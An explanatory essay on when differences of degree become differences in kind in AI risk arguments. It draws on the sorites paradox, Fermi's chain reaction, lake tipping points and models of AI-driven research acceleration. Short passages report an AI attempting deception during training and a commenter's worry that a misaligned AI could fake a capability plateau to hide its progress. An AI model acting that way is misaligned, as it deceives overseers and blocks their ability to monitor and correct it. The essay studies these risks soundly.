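# When differences of degree become differences in kind in AI risk arguments

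## What turns a difference of degree into a difference in kind

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe depend on a claim about thresholds. As AI systems become more capable, cheaper and more numerous, experience with one generation is a fair guide to the next for a while. According to these arguments, further increases past some threshold produce something new, and that experience stops applying. Researchers have made such claims about AI that speeds up AI research, abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, bad behaviour that spreads between AI agents, and the point at which an AI could expect to win if it turned on its developers.

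Two things differ in degree when one has more of something they both have. They differ in kind when the difference changes which rules or outcomes apply. Water at 5°C differs in degree from water at 30°C, but water at minus 5°C differs from both in kind, at least for someone who wants to walk across a lake, because ice can hold a person's weight. A threshold is any value at which someone says something changes, whether or not a mechanism causes a change at that value.

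People usually claim that AI is different in kind when answering someone who finds the past reassuring. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive gradually and regard it as a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a transformation can be slow and still be "categorically different" from earlier ones. *But AI is Different*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous AgentMa (2026), collects three more such exchanges. In the first, one side argues that people can control AI because societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia, and the other replies that slaves had human goals and limited power. In the second, one side sees no reason to expect AI to maximise anything single-mindedly, since neither humans nor chimpanzees do, and the other replies that a clever enough system will find proxies to maximise and workarounds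 nobody foresaw. In the third, one side argues that AI is not yet improving itself, since no company has fired its programmers to buy more computing power, and the other replies that a system one step above us will get round the limits that bind us.

AgentMa objects that the defender's reply in each exchange can't be refuted. A defender can always say that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, lies outside any sample of past cases, or that enough intelligence dissolves any bottleneck. Because nobody has specified the future system, the defender can suppose that it differs from the precedent in whatever way the argument requires. Evidence from present systems can't disprove such a premise, and AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%. AgentMa adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what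 ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

A reader, Vivek S, commented under the post that past technologies are a fairly good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. He or she considered them little help in predicting whether AI will automate all human thinking work, because AI has a clear way of doing so and electricity and television never did. For questions such as how likely humans are to lose control of their future, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual reasoning, despite its faults. Under the newsletter version of *But AI is Different*, a commenter describing itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci argued that assuming an unprecedented system fits a comforting precedent is as much of a guess as assuming it doesn't.

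AgentMa has a real target, I think most readers of this literature would agree.

No observation could contradict the bare claim that a superintelligence would be too different for comparison, so AgentMa is right to be suspicious of a difference in kind that is merely asserted. But this criticism applies to some of the three exchanges more than others. People can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether a stronger effect would reinforce itself can be answered mathematically. A claimed difference in kind is worth considering if it comes with a cause and a way to check it.

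### The heap of sand

Critics of threshold claims often object that nobody can say where the threshold is. No single model release seems to separate harmless AI from dangerous AI, so perhaps nothing does. This is a version of the sorites problem, the puzzle that no single small step seems to change a thing's category, although many together do. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) traces the puzzle to Eubulides in the fourth century BC.

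One grain of sand does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, since a single grain is too little to make the difference. If two do not, three do not. Carry on for long enough and it follows that a million grains do not make a heap. Start instead from a million grains and take them away one at a time, and the same reasoning proves that a single grain is a heap. In symbols, let F(n) stand for "n grains do not make a heap":

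F(1) is true.
For every n, if F(n) then F(n + 1).
Therefore F(n) is true for every n.

Rejecting the second line to avoid the conclusion is just as odd. If F(1) is true and F(1,000,000) is false, then for some number n, n grains don't make a heap and n + 1 grains do. Competent speakers apparently must draw a line but can't. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington points to the same pattern in ordinary life, with the examples of a dieter for whom one more chocolate never matters and an unwelcome task that can always wait until tomorrow.

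Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument has a flaw but disagree about where it lies. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that the sharp line exists but nobody can find it. On their view, the way people use the word "heap" fixes the line, but no one can survey all that usage or work out how it yields a boundary. This position keeps ordinary logic intact, but it requires a belief that even its defenders find implausible.

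Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, say that a vague word like "heap" has many acceptable precise versions, and that a sentence is true when it is true on all of them. "Some grain makes the difference" is then true, because each precise version has such a grain, but no particular grain makes the difference on all of them. Critics find it hard to accept that "some grain makes the difference" can be true when it isn't true of any particular grain.

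A third group holds that truth comes in degrees. Suppose each extra grain makes "this is not a heap" less true by one millionth. Each step of the argument is then very nearly true, but a million tiny losses add up to a falsehood. The difficulty is explaining where such numbers come from and whether one scale can work for a word with several dimensions, such as "red" (or perhaps "intelligent").

Contextualists think that the line moves as people look for it. Speakers always give two neighbouring piles the same label when they consider them together, and when a speaker going along the series switches from "not a heap" to "heap", they relabel the last few piles as heaps too. So no one finds the boundary between two neighbours. Critics usually object that this explains why the argument fools people, but not what is wrong with it.

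All four camps agree that a million grains, suitably piled, make a heap and that one grain does not. Two things can differ even if no sharp line separates them, so a critic who shows that there is no first dangerous AI system has not shown that no AI systems are dangerous.

The converse mistake, treating a defined cutoff as a difference in kind, is at least as common. A regulator could define a heap as 10,000 grains or more, and the definition might be useful, but the ten-thousandth grain would land exactly like the one before it. A precise definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do, would likewise set a cutoff without showing that anything else changes there. Sand does have a physical threshold. As you pour dry sand onto a table, the sides of the pile steepen until, at a little over thirty degrees, the grains start to slide. That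 angle depends on the friction and shape of the grains, not on how anyone defines a heap.

### Quantity and quality from Hegel to Anderson

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel treated these two sorts of case as one. In *Hegel's Science of Logic*, a work of the 1810s, he held that a thing's quantity can vary within a range while its quality stays the same, but that at some point the quality changes too. He called a series of such points a nodal line. He thought it a mistake to explain the change at a node by the gradual approach to it, because gradual change leaves quality alone and the transition itself is a leap. *Hegel's phenomenology of spirit* (1997) quotes his example of water, which is a good one because cooling water does not harden little by little until it is ice. In an earlier chapter of the *Logic*, however, Hegel also treats the bald head and the heap as ancient examples of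 quantity turning into quality. A thermometer can measure the temperature at which water freezes, but no instrument can find the number of hairs at which baldness begins. Hegel's general principle does not help us tell which of the two a new case resembles.

In *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin judged the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, however great, to be "one of degree and not of kind". He also compared an ant with a scale insect, which hardly moves. He thought that their mental powers differ more than those of a human and an ape, yet naturalists put both insects in the same class. This is a fair argument about classification, but it offers little reassurance about power, because a difference of degree has been enough to let humans decide whether other primates keep their forests.

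The American philosopher Mortimer Adler supplied the most useful definitions. In *Intellect*, a chapter republished after his death, Adler (2020) writes that a long runway and a short one differ in degree, while a vertebrate and an invertebrate differ in kind, because only one has a backbone. He calls a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference of degree produces it. Ice, water and steam differ in this way, because they consist of the same molecules moving differently. A difference in kind is radical if no difference of degree accounts for it. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation paper, quotes Adler's earlier wording, in which the superficial case has one thing above and the other below "a critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". She also reports his category of merely apparent differences in kind, where the gap is wide and the intermediates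 could exist but happen to be missing.

Adler believed that human conceptual thought was radically different from anything in animals, though he admitted that he could offer no other example of such a difference in nature. In a 1967 lecture, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, Adler (2007) said that the machine Alan Turing had proposed, which converses in writing, could prove him wrong. If questioners could only guess which party was the machine, then matter could think and the human difference was superficial. Repeated failures by such machines would make the radical view more probable but would not prove it. Chatbots can now discuss any subject in ordinary English, which seems to count against him.

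Arguments about AI risk don't need a radical difference in kind. Most need a superficial one, which is a threshold in a continuum of degrees, and their proponents have to show that it exists. The word "superficial" is misleading, because ice differs only superficially from water but can hold a person's weight. Economos pointed out that a bare difference in kind means little on Adler's definition, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Some differences in kind may also depend on the model in use. A cupful of molecules has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but that is because physicists don't define temperature for single molecules. Both points favour asking about outcomes, since almost any two things differ in some property.

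In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) explained how more of the same can become different. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore work out the behaviour of large systems from those laws alone. His first example is a series of increasingly heavy molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid that inverts, or turns itself inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although in theory it should still invert in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts, and chemists can ignore the possibility.

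The series has no sharp boundary between molecules that invert and molecules that cannot. The rate of inversion just falls until the old rule is no longer useful. Anderson adds that phase transitions, such as the formation of a crystal, are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A glass of water is close enough to that limit for any practical purpose, while a small atomic nucleus only approaches it. He warns that there might be no useful parallel between the simple cases in physics and truly complex cultural or biological ones. But he still ends with Marx, on quantitative differences becoming qualitative, and with an exchange in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that they have more money.

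### Steps and steep slopes

If even freezing is, strictly speaking, a very steep slope, one might ask whether the difference between a slope and a step matters. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks this difference lies behind many disagreements in the field. Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) contrasts the Heaviside step function, which jumps from zero to one at some value, with a continuous function so steep that the two look the same from far enough away.

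Somebody who expects a true step in AI capability divides AI into weak systems, which cannot kill anyone or help much with safety, and strong systems, which could do both. On this view, what developers learn from the weak systems does not carry over to the strong ones. If capability rises along a slope instead, some systems will attempt deception and be bad at it. Kulveit imagines a developer who keeps testing a model during training on tasks that would reveal deception. Because the model does not go from hopeless to lethal in one training step, the developer gets a warning, some evidence about which remedies work, and more than one try. Developers might also be able to align a system about as capable as they are and use it to help with the next. As Kulveit says, none of this makes AI safe. People could align every individual system tolerably well and still end up powerless in a world they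 no longer understand.

The best objection comes from a commenter who imagined a new training method that takes an AI from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. The change is continuous, but the commenter could see no practical difference between it and a jump. The commenter added that even two years might be wasted, because safety problems could take longer to solve and competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter argued that a continuous change becomes discontinuous in practice once it runs faster than the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Kulveit replied that such a powerful method would probably have predecessors that had already changed the world, and that during a continuous change a developer with fast enough oversight can still stop.

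Much of this dispute depends on how long the change takes compared with how long people need to notice it and act. No one can act partway through a true step, however quick they are. A slope 24 hours long is effectively a step for a company whose safety committee meets once a month, but it remains a slope for an automatic monitor that can halt training within minutes, provided that the intermediate values are visible. They may not be. A third commenter asked how developers would know that a misaligned AI was still improving if it had reason to fake a plateau at about human level.

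A jump may come from the choice of axis, since ability can rise smoothly over time but shoot up when plotted against computing power. A system that moves smoothly at every instant can also have a long-run outcome that flips with a tiny change in where it starts. For example, a ball released near the top of a ridge rolls smoothly, but a slight shift in its starting point can send it into the other valley. So even if one variable changes smoothly, something else may change in kind.

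### Four questions for a claimed threshold

A claim that AI will become different in kind past some point needs answers to four questions:

1. Which quantity is rising?
2. Which outcome changes, apart from the name people give it?
3. What mechanism places the change at a definite value?
4. What measurement would show which side of that value things are on now?

All four questions are easy to answer for a lake in winter. The temperature is falling (the test works whether the quantity rises or falls), the surface begins to bear weight, the cause is that water molecules lock together when they move slowly enough, and a thermometer and a drill can measure how far the process has gone. The heap of sand fails the second question, because nothing changes at the chosen number of grains except the word. The fourth question answers AgentMa's complaint, because somebody who has named a measurement in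 advance can turn out to be wrong.

The answers can lead to any of eight verdicts.

| Verdict | What happens | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | A process that spreads or feeds on itself dies out below the value and grows above it | An epidemic in which each case causes, on average, more than one other |
| Tipping point | A stable state disappears, and the system moves to another from which it does not return by the same path | A clear lake that fertiliser turns murky |
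| Switch in an agent's choice | The value of each option changes smoothly, but the best option flips | A tenant who buys a home once a mortgage costs less than rent |
| Absorbing state | The system enters a condition that it cannot leave | Extinction |
| Steep but smooth change | The outcome changes fast, with intermediate values throughout | A patient falling asleep as the dose of a sedative rises |
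| Effect of the measure | The thing itself changes smoothly and the score jumps | A pass rate that soars when a class edges over the pass mark |
| Conventional line | People decide where the boundary goes | The age of majority |
| Vague word | Clear cases exist on both sides, with no definite boundary between them | A heap |

More than one verdict can apply to the same case. The speed limit on a bend is a conventional line, and it may be a round number because drivers remember round numbers. But the bend also has a speed at which tyres lose their grip, which depends on the radius and the road surface, regardless of the posted limit.

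## How chain reactions, epidemics and lakes cross a threshold

In the simplest process with a real threshold, which mathematicians call a branching process, each event causes more events of the same kind. A neutron splits a uranium atom and frees more neutrons, or a person with measles infects other people. The long-run outcome depends mostly on k, the average number of new events each event directly causes. In an epidemic, k is the reproduction number. The same arithmetic would apply to a bad habit that AI agents pick up from one another.

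### Below one and above one

Suppose k is less than one. A single event causes k others on average, those cause k² between them, and so on, so the expected total is

T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying every term by k gives the same list without the leading 1. So kT = T − 1, and therefore

T = 1/(1 − k).

If each event triggers k more on average, the expected total for a chain started by one event is 2 events at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. The last step raises k by less than 1% and multiplies the total by ten, but every chain still dies out because k is below the threshold of 1. Someone who saw only the totals might well think the process had already crossed it.

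Chain sizes also vary widely around these averages. If the number of direct effects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for many small independent chances, slightly more than half of all chains at k = 0.99 stop after one or two events, and a few very large chains bring the average up to 100. A long run of short chains is therefore weak evidence that k is far below one.

Above one, a chain may go on forever. Call the chance of this s. Each event that the first one causes starts a chain of its own, which also has a chance s of lasting forever. On average, then, the first event has ks direct offspring whose chains never end, and under the Poisson assumption the chance that it has none is e^(−ks). The whole chain dies out only in that case, so

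1 − s = e^(−ks).

Setting s to zero always solves this equation, and there is no other solution when k is one or less. When k is above one, there is also a positive solution, which is the true chance of survival. This chance is about 2% at k = 1.01, 18% at k = 1.1, 58% at k = 1.5 and 80% at k = 2.

This chance stays at zero until k reaches one and then climbs continuously, so its graph has a corner there but no step. At k = 1.01, about one chain in fifty would be expected to last. A critical point can therefore be definite even though nothing jumps when a process crosses it.

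The threshold is an average of one whatever the distribution, but the chance that a chain never ends depends on the distribution. If nine in ten patients infect nobody and the tenth infects twenty people, the average is two, as in the last Poisson example, but a single case has only about an 8% chance of starting an unending chain, because most chains end with their first patient.

### Epidemics run out of people

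A reproduction number is a product of ordinary quantities. If a sick person meets ten people a day, infects one in fifty of them and stays infectious for ten days, the number is 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2. Halving any of the three quantities brings it down to one, which is the threshold. Each generation of cases is larger than the one before if the number is above one, and smaller if it is below. The halved value of each quantity matters only because of its effect on the product.

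Immunity works the same way. If a fraction v of the population is immune, a disease that starts with reproduction number R has an effective reproduction number of R(1 − v), which falls below one when v exceeds 1 − 1/R. More than half the population has to be immune when R = 2, and more than three quarters when R = 4.

Real epidemics can't continue forever, because they use up the people they could infect. Suppose a fraction s of a large, well-mixed town eventually catches the disease. Each resident is then exposed Rs times on average and escapes infection with probability e^(−Rs), which gives the survival equation again with R in place of k. An unchecked epidemic with R = 2 infects about 80% of the town, and one with R = 1.1 infects about 18%.

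At R = 2, however, the effective number falls to one once half the town has had the disease, and another 30% catch it afterwards. So many people are ill by then that they cause many new cases, even though each infects fewer than one other person on average. Bringing a reproduction number back below one therefore ends the growth but does not undo it, and delay does more harm the larger the outbreak has become.

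The reproduction number alone doesn't determine how fast a disease spreads. That also depends on the generation time, which is how long the disease takes to pass from one person to the next. At R = 2, new infections double every three days if the generation time is three days, but every three years if it is three years. Both diseases are above the threshold, but a health ministry would treat them very differently.

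### The first reactor

On 2 December 1942, physicists led by Enrico Fermi deliberately took a chain reaction past k = 1. They had built a pile of graphite blocks and uranium lumps in a court beneath the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and graphite slows them, which makes them more likely to split other atoms. Some neutrons escape through the pile's surface, but a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them, so each new layer raised k.

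Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, explains how the team located the threshold before reaching it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each one starts a chain. As k approaches one, these chains lengthen roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − k), and the neutron count rises. Every night the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and every morning they measured its radioactivity. The reading was 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 470 at 36 layers, 1,940 at 47 and 12,400 at 54.

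It is hard to tell from counts like these where the curve will become infinite. Fermi therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, which gave a ratio that would reach zero when the count became infinite. The ratio would have stayed constant if an infinitely large pile of the same materials had a k of exactly one. It fell from 390 at 15 layers to 9.5 at 54, and extrapolating the line gave zero at about the 56th layer. The builders stopped at the 57th. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi could predict the critical size almost to the brick, days in advance.

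Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the finished pile's neutron reproduction factor below one. During the test, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. At each step the counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart recorder climbed, then levelled off where Fermi had said it would. In mid-afternoon Weil withdrew the rod another foot. Fermi told a colleague that this time the trace would not level off, and it did not. Fermi wrote ten years later that the event was unspectacular and that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed".

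With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. The Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) gives the power reached that day as half a watt. That was harmless, but twenty more doublings would have raised it to half a megawatt if nothing had slowed the reaction. In case the reaction got out of control, one man stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three others waited on a platform to flood the pile with cadmium solution.

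They had time to use these precautions because some of the neutrons from uranium fission appear late. At k = 1.0006 the number of neutrons takes about 1,150 generations to double. A neutron in a graphite pile lasts about a thousandth of a second, so if every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission, the reaction would have doubled in about a second. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* reproduces a measurement of the late neutrons that Snell, Nedzel and Ibser made a few months before the test. They bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, switched the machine off and filmed the dials of a counter as it registered the neutrons that were still appearing. About 1% of fission neutrons appeared at least a hundredth of a second late, and the slowest group had a half-life of 57 seconds.

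A typical delayed neutron takes ten seconds or more to appear. Even at 1% of the total, delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to a tenth of a second or more, so 1,150 generations take a couple of minutes, close to what Fermi observed.

This protection has a limit. If 1% of neutrons are delayed, the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, have a reproduction number of about 0.99k. While that number stays below one, the reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. Once k passes about 1.01, a boundary engineers call prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain without the delayed ones. In an ordinary reactor the neutrons double in minutes or perhaps seconds, according to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, but with prompt neutrons alone they double in a small fraction of a second. That is too fast for anyone with an axe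 to react. Later measurements put the delayed share nearer to 0.65%, which lowers the boundary to about 1.0065. On either figure, Fermi's pile went less than a tenth of the way from k = 1 to prompt criticality.

A chain reaction can start to sustain itself long before it grows too fast to stop. The two events have different causes, and a designer can allow the first while preventing the second. The Smyth Report recommends that no single control rod should change k by more than 0.002, so that pulling one rod out of a steadily running pile can't bring it close to growing that fast. For any feedback loop, including one in which AI improves AI research, it likewise matters whether the gain exceeds one and how long each cycle takes.

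### A lake that turns murky

The Chicago reaction was easy to reverse. When the rods went back in, k fell below one and the neutrons died away. A tipping point is harder to reverse, because the effect may persist after the cause is gone.

Ecologists' standard example is a shallow lake that receives more and more fertiliser and sewage. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two self-sustaining states, one clear and one murky. In a clear lake, enough light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. The plants keep the water clear by holding the mud in place, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, too little light gets through for plants to grow. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud, and the fish also eat the animals that would have eaten the algae.

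One short equation reproduces this pattern, although it leaves out nearly all the biology:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the murkiness of the water, measured from a midpoint so that negative values mean clear and positive values mean murky, and r is the supply of nutrients, also measured from a midpoint. The left side is the rate at which the murkiness changes. On the right, the x term is the feedback, which makes a murky lake murkier and a clear one clearer, and the −x³ term stops this from going on without limit.

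The lake is at rest when the right side equals zero. With r = 0, that happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. If something nudges the lake away from −1 or 1, it goes back, so those states are stable. The state at zero is like the top of a ridge, from which the smallest nudge sends the lake down one side or the other. Solving the equation for other values of r gives the following:

| Nutrients (r) | Clear state (x) | Ridge (x) | Murky state (x) | Time a clear lake needs to recover from a small disturbance (r = 0 counts as 1) |
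|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none | none | 0.6 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 | no clear state |

As r rises from zero to 0.38, the clear lake gets only slightly murkier, while the ridge moves towards it. The two meet and disappear where the curve r = x³ − x turns round. Its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero at x = −0.577, where r = 0.385. When r is just above this value, nothing holds the lake near x = −0.6, and it slides to about x = 1.15.

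Suppose the local farmers then cut the nutrients back to r = 0.3. The water stays murky because the lake is already in the murky state, which is still stable, at 1.13. Even cutting r to zero doesn't clear it. By symmetry, the murky state vanishes and the lake clears only when r falls to −0.385. Between −0.385 and 0.385, the state of the lake depends on its history as well as the nutrient level. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

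More realistic models behave in the same way. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* reports a simulation of a whole lake ecosystem in which the water can be either clear or murky when the lake receives between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. A clear lake in this model turns murky at the upper figure, and the supply then has to fall by almost two thirds before the water clears again. Inside that range, a big enough shock can also tip the lake from one state to the other with no change in nutrients. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* gives the example of cutting water plants that get in people's way.

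Feedback does not always produce a tipping point. If the x term in the equation becomes ax, where a is the strength of the feedback, the two thresholds lie at plus and minus 2(a/3)^(3/2). Halving the feedback from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to about ±0.136. At a = 0 they merge, and when a is negative there is one stable state for each level of nutrients. The lake may still change quickly as nutrients rise, but the change is smooth, and the lake returns by the same path when they fall. An experimental paper, *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, is consistent with this. The word "apparent" in its title is important because a system that responds slowly also lags behind its cause in both directions. The only sure way to distinguish a lag from two stable states is to hold the cause steady and wait.

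Researchers disagree about whether many real lakes have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, argue that the theory does not account for the long-term records of chlorophyll, the green pigment that ecologists use to measure algae. The equation proves that feedback can create a tipping point, but finding out whether a particular lake has one takes measurements of that lake. A claim that a society or economy is about to tip needs the same kind of evidence.

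### Slow recovery as a warning

The last column of the table suggests a way to detect an approaching tipping point. Near a stable state, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which falls to zero at the threshold. A clear lake at r = 0.38 looks healthy, but after a storm it takes about ten times as long to settle as it would at r = 0. Ecologists can measure this slowdown directly by timing the recovery, or look for its side effects in ordinary records, where fluctuations grow larger and each measurement becomes more like the previous one.

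The same thing happens near k = 1. In a branching process, a burst of extra events shrinks by a factor of k in each generation. At k = 0.5 it falls to 1% of its original size in about seven generations, but at k = 0.99 it takes about 460. Fermi noticed this in his pile, where the neutron level took around four hours to settle when one of the control strips was a centimetre from its critical position.

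Early-warning signals of this kind have a mixed record outside models, with both missed collapses and false alarms. The equation helps explain the misses. At r = 0.3 the lake takes only about twice as long to recover as at r = 0, which would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data. Yet a single storm that pushes x from −0.79 past −0.34 will tip it. The warning also depends on the cause changing slowly. If nutrients pour in over a single season, the lake may pass the threshold before anyone has seen it recover from a disturbance.

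Slower recovery can be a false alarm because recovery also slows where a system's response is steep but has no tipping point. With a = −0.1 the lake has no tipping point, yet it recovers nearly thirty times more slowly at r = 0 than at r = −1. Fluctuations can also grow for other reasons, such as a run of stormy years. And a system can approach a threshold and then retreat, so a warning can be correct even if no collapse follows. Slower recovery is therefore best treated as a reason to examine the mechanism more closely.

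Fermi's forecast was much better than those ecologists can make for lakes because he already knew the mechanism. He had measured the materials and knew that a pile of them would become critical at some size, so he needed the neutron counts only to find out at which layer that would happen. Ecologists watching a lake often have to infer both whether a tipping point exists and where it is from the same few fluctuations.

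### Why size makes a threshold sharp

Anderson remarked that phase transitions are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems. This applies even to freezing water, which looks like the clearest threshold of all.

Physicists calculate the properties of a material in equilibrium from its partition function. To obtain it, they list every possible arrangement of the particles, give each one the weight e^(−E/T), where E is its energy and T the temperature in suitable units, and add up the weights. Each weight changes smoothly with temperature. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, points out that a finite sum of smooth positive terms is also smooth and positive, so the quantities physicists derive from it by taking logarithms and slopes are smooth too. A jump can appear only if the sum has infinitely many terms. At a meeting in 1937, physicists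 could not agree whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

A magnet's response to a magnetic field becomes sharper as the number of atoms grows. In a simple model, each of N atoms acts as a tiny magnet pointing up or down, and it is cold enough for them all to point the same way. A field of strength h gives "up" a weight of e^(Nh) and "down" a weight of e^(−Nh). The average magnetisation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is the difference between these weights divided by their sum, which is tanh(Nh). This is a smooth S-shaped curve with slope N at h = 0. For a single atom, the field has to change from about −1.5 to 1.5 to take the magnetisation from −0.9 to 0.9. For ten atoms, it has to change a tenth as much. For the 10²³ or so atoms in a small lump of iron, the change is far too small for any instrument to detect,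 so the magnet appears to flip at h = 0.

This raises a philosophical puzzle that *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) discusses at length. Real objects are finite, real objects undergo phase transitions, and textbooks define a phase transition as a point where the partition function fails to be smooth. These statements can't all be true. The obvious remedy is to drop the textbook definition, but *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) notes that physicists would then need another account of what phase transitions have in common. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that new behaviour already appears in large finite systems, in a weaker but still vivid form, and that this weaker form is the physically real one. He seems right, at least for practical questions such as whether a frozen pond will bear a person's weight.

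Results derived for infinitely large systems become less accurate as systems shrink. The survival chances for a branching process also assume an unlimited supply of people to infect. In a city, an epidemic with R = 0.9 and one with R = 1.1 usually end very differently if each begins with a few dozen cases. In a household of five, both might infect one or two people and stop, and the outcome wouldn't show whether R was above or below 1.

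A jump also doesn't guarantee a difference in kind. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that water's density drops abruptly when it boils in an open pan, but that at high enough pressure the jump disappears. An experimenter can turn liquid into gas without any abrupt change by raising the pressure, heating the water and then lowering the pressure again. McKenzie therefore regards the difference between a liquid and a gas as one of degree, however large. A magnet that forms as iron cools is closer to the branching process, since its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump but begins at a definite temperature. Glass has no such definite temperature. McKenzie lists glasses among the materials that acquire new properties through a smooth crossover, as the liquid gradually thickens on cooling until it is a solid that can bear weight.

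## When AI research by AI would sustain its own acceleration

If AI systems do AI research, better systems can build still better ones, much as neutrons in Fermi's pile freed more neutrons. The threshold in this feedback loop has the clearest mathematics of all the claimed AI thresholds.

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Technological Singularity*, a later essay, quotes the passage at length, including Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century and his condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to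 keep it under control".

### The step Good left out

Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose every machine designs a better one, but the first adds ten points on some scale of ability, its successor adds five, the next adds two and a half, and so on. The improvements never end, but the total gain never reaches 20 points, because the gains halve each time, as in a chain reaction with k = 0.5. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink too fast, and they might shrink too fast because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and add that the loop could also stall if it needs something AI can't supply.

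Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to compare the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of research. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples with each doubling while the workforce only doubles.

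If each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, each three quarters as long as the one before. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. If the number of papers required instead exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months.

AI does all the research in every version of this model. So fully automating AI research, which people often treat as the threshold, does not determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

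### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a general equation for this problem in 1995, and several recent models of AI progress start from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power), L is research effort, and δ is a constant. The crowding exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

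Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If research effort (L) stays constant, growth slows as efficiency (A) rises. At β = 0.5, the growth rate halves every time efficiency quadruples. Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. Jones thought that technology had kept growing because the number of people working on it had grown too.

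Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ > β and slows down if λ < β. Better software supplies more research labour, but it also leaves harder problems for that labour to solve. Progress sustains its own acceleration when the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty.

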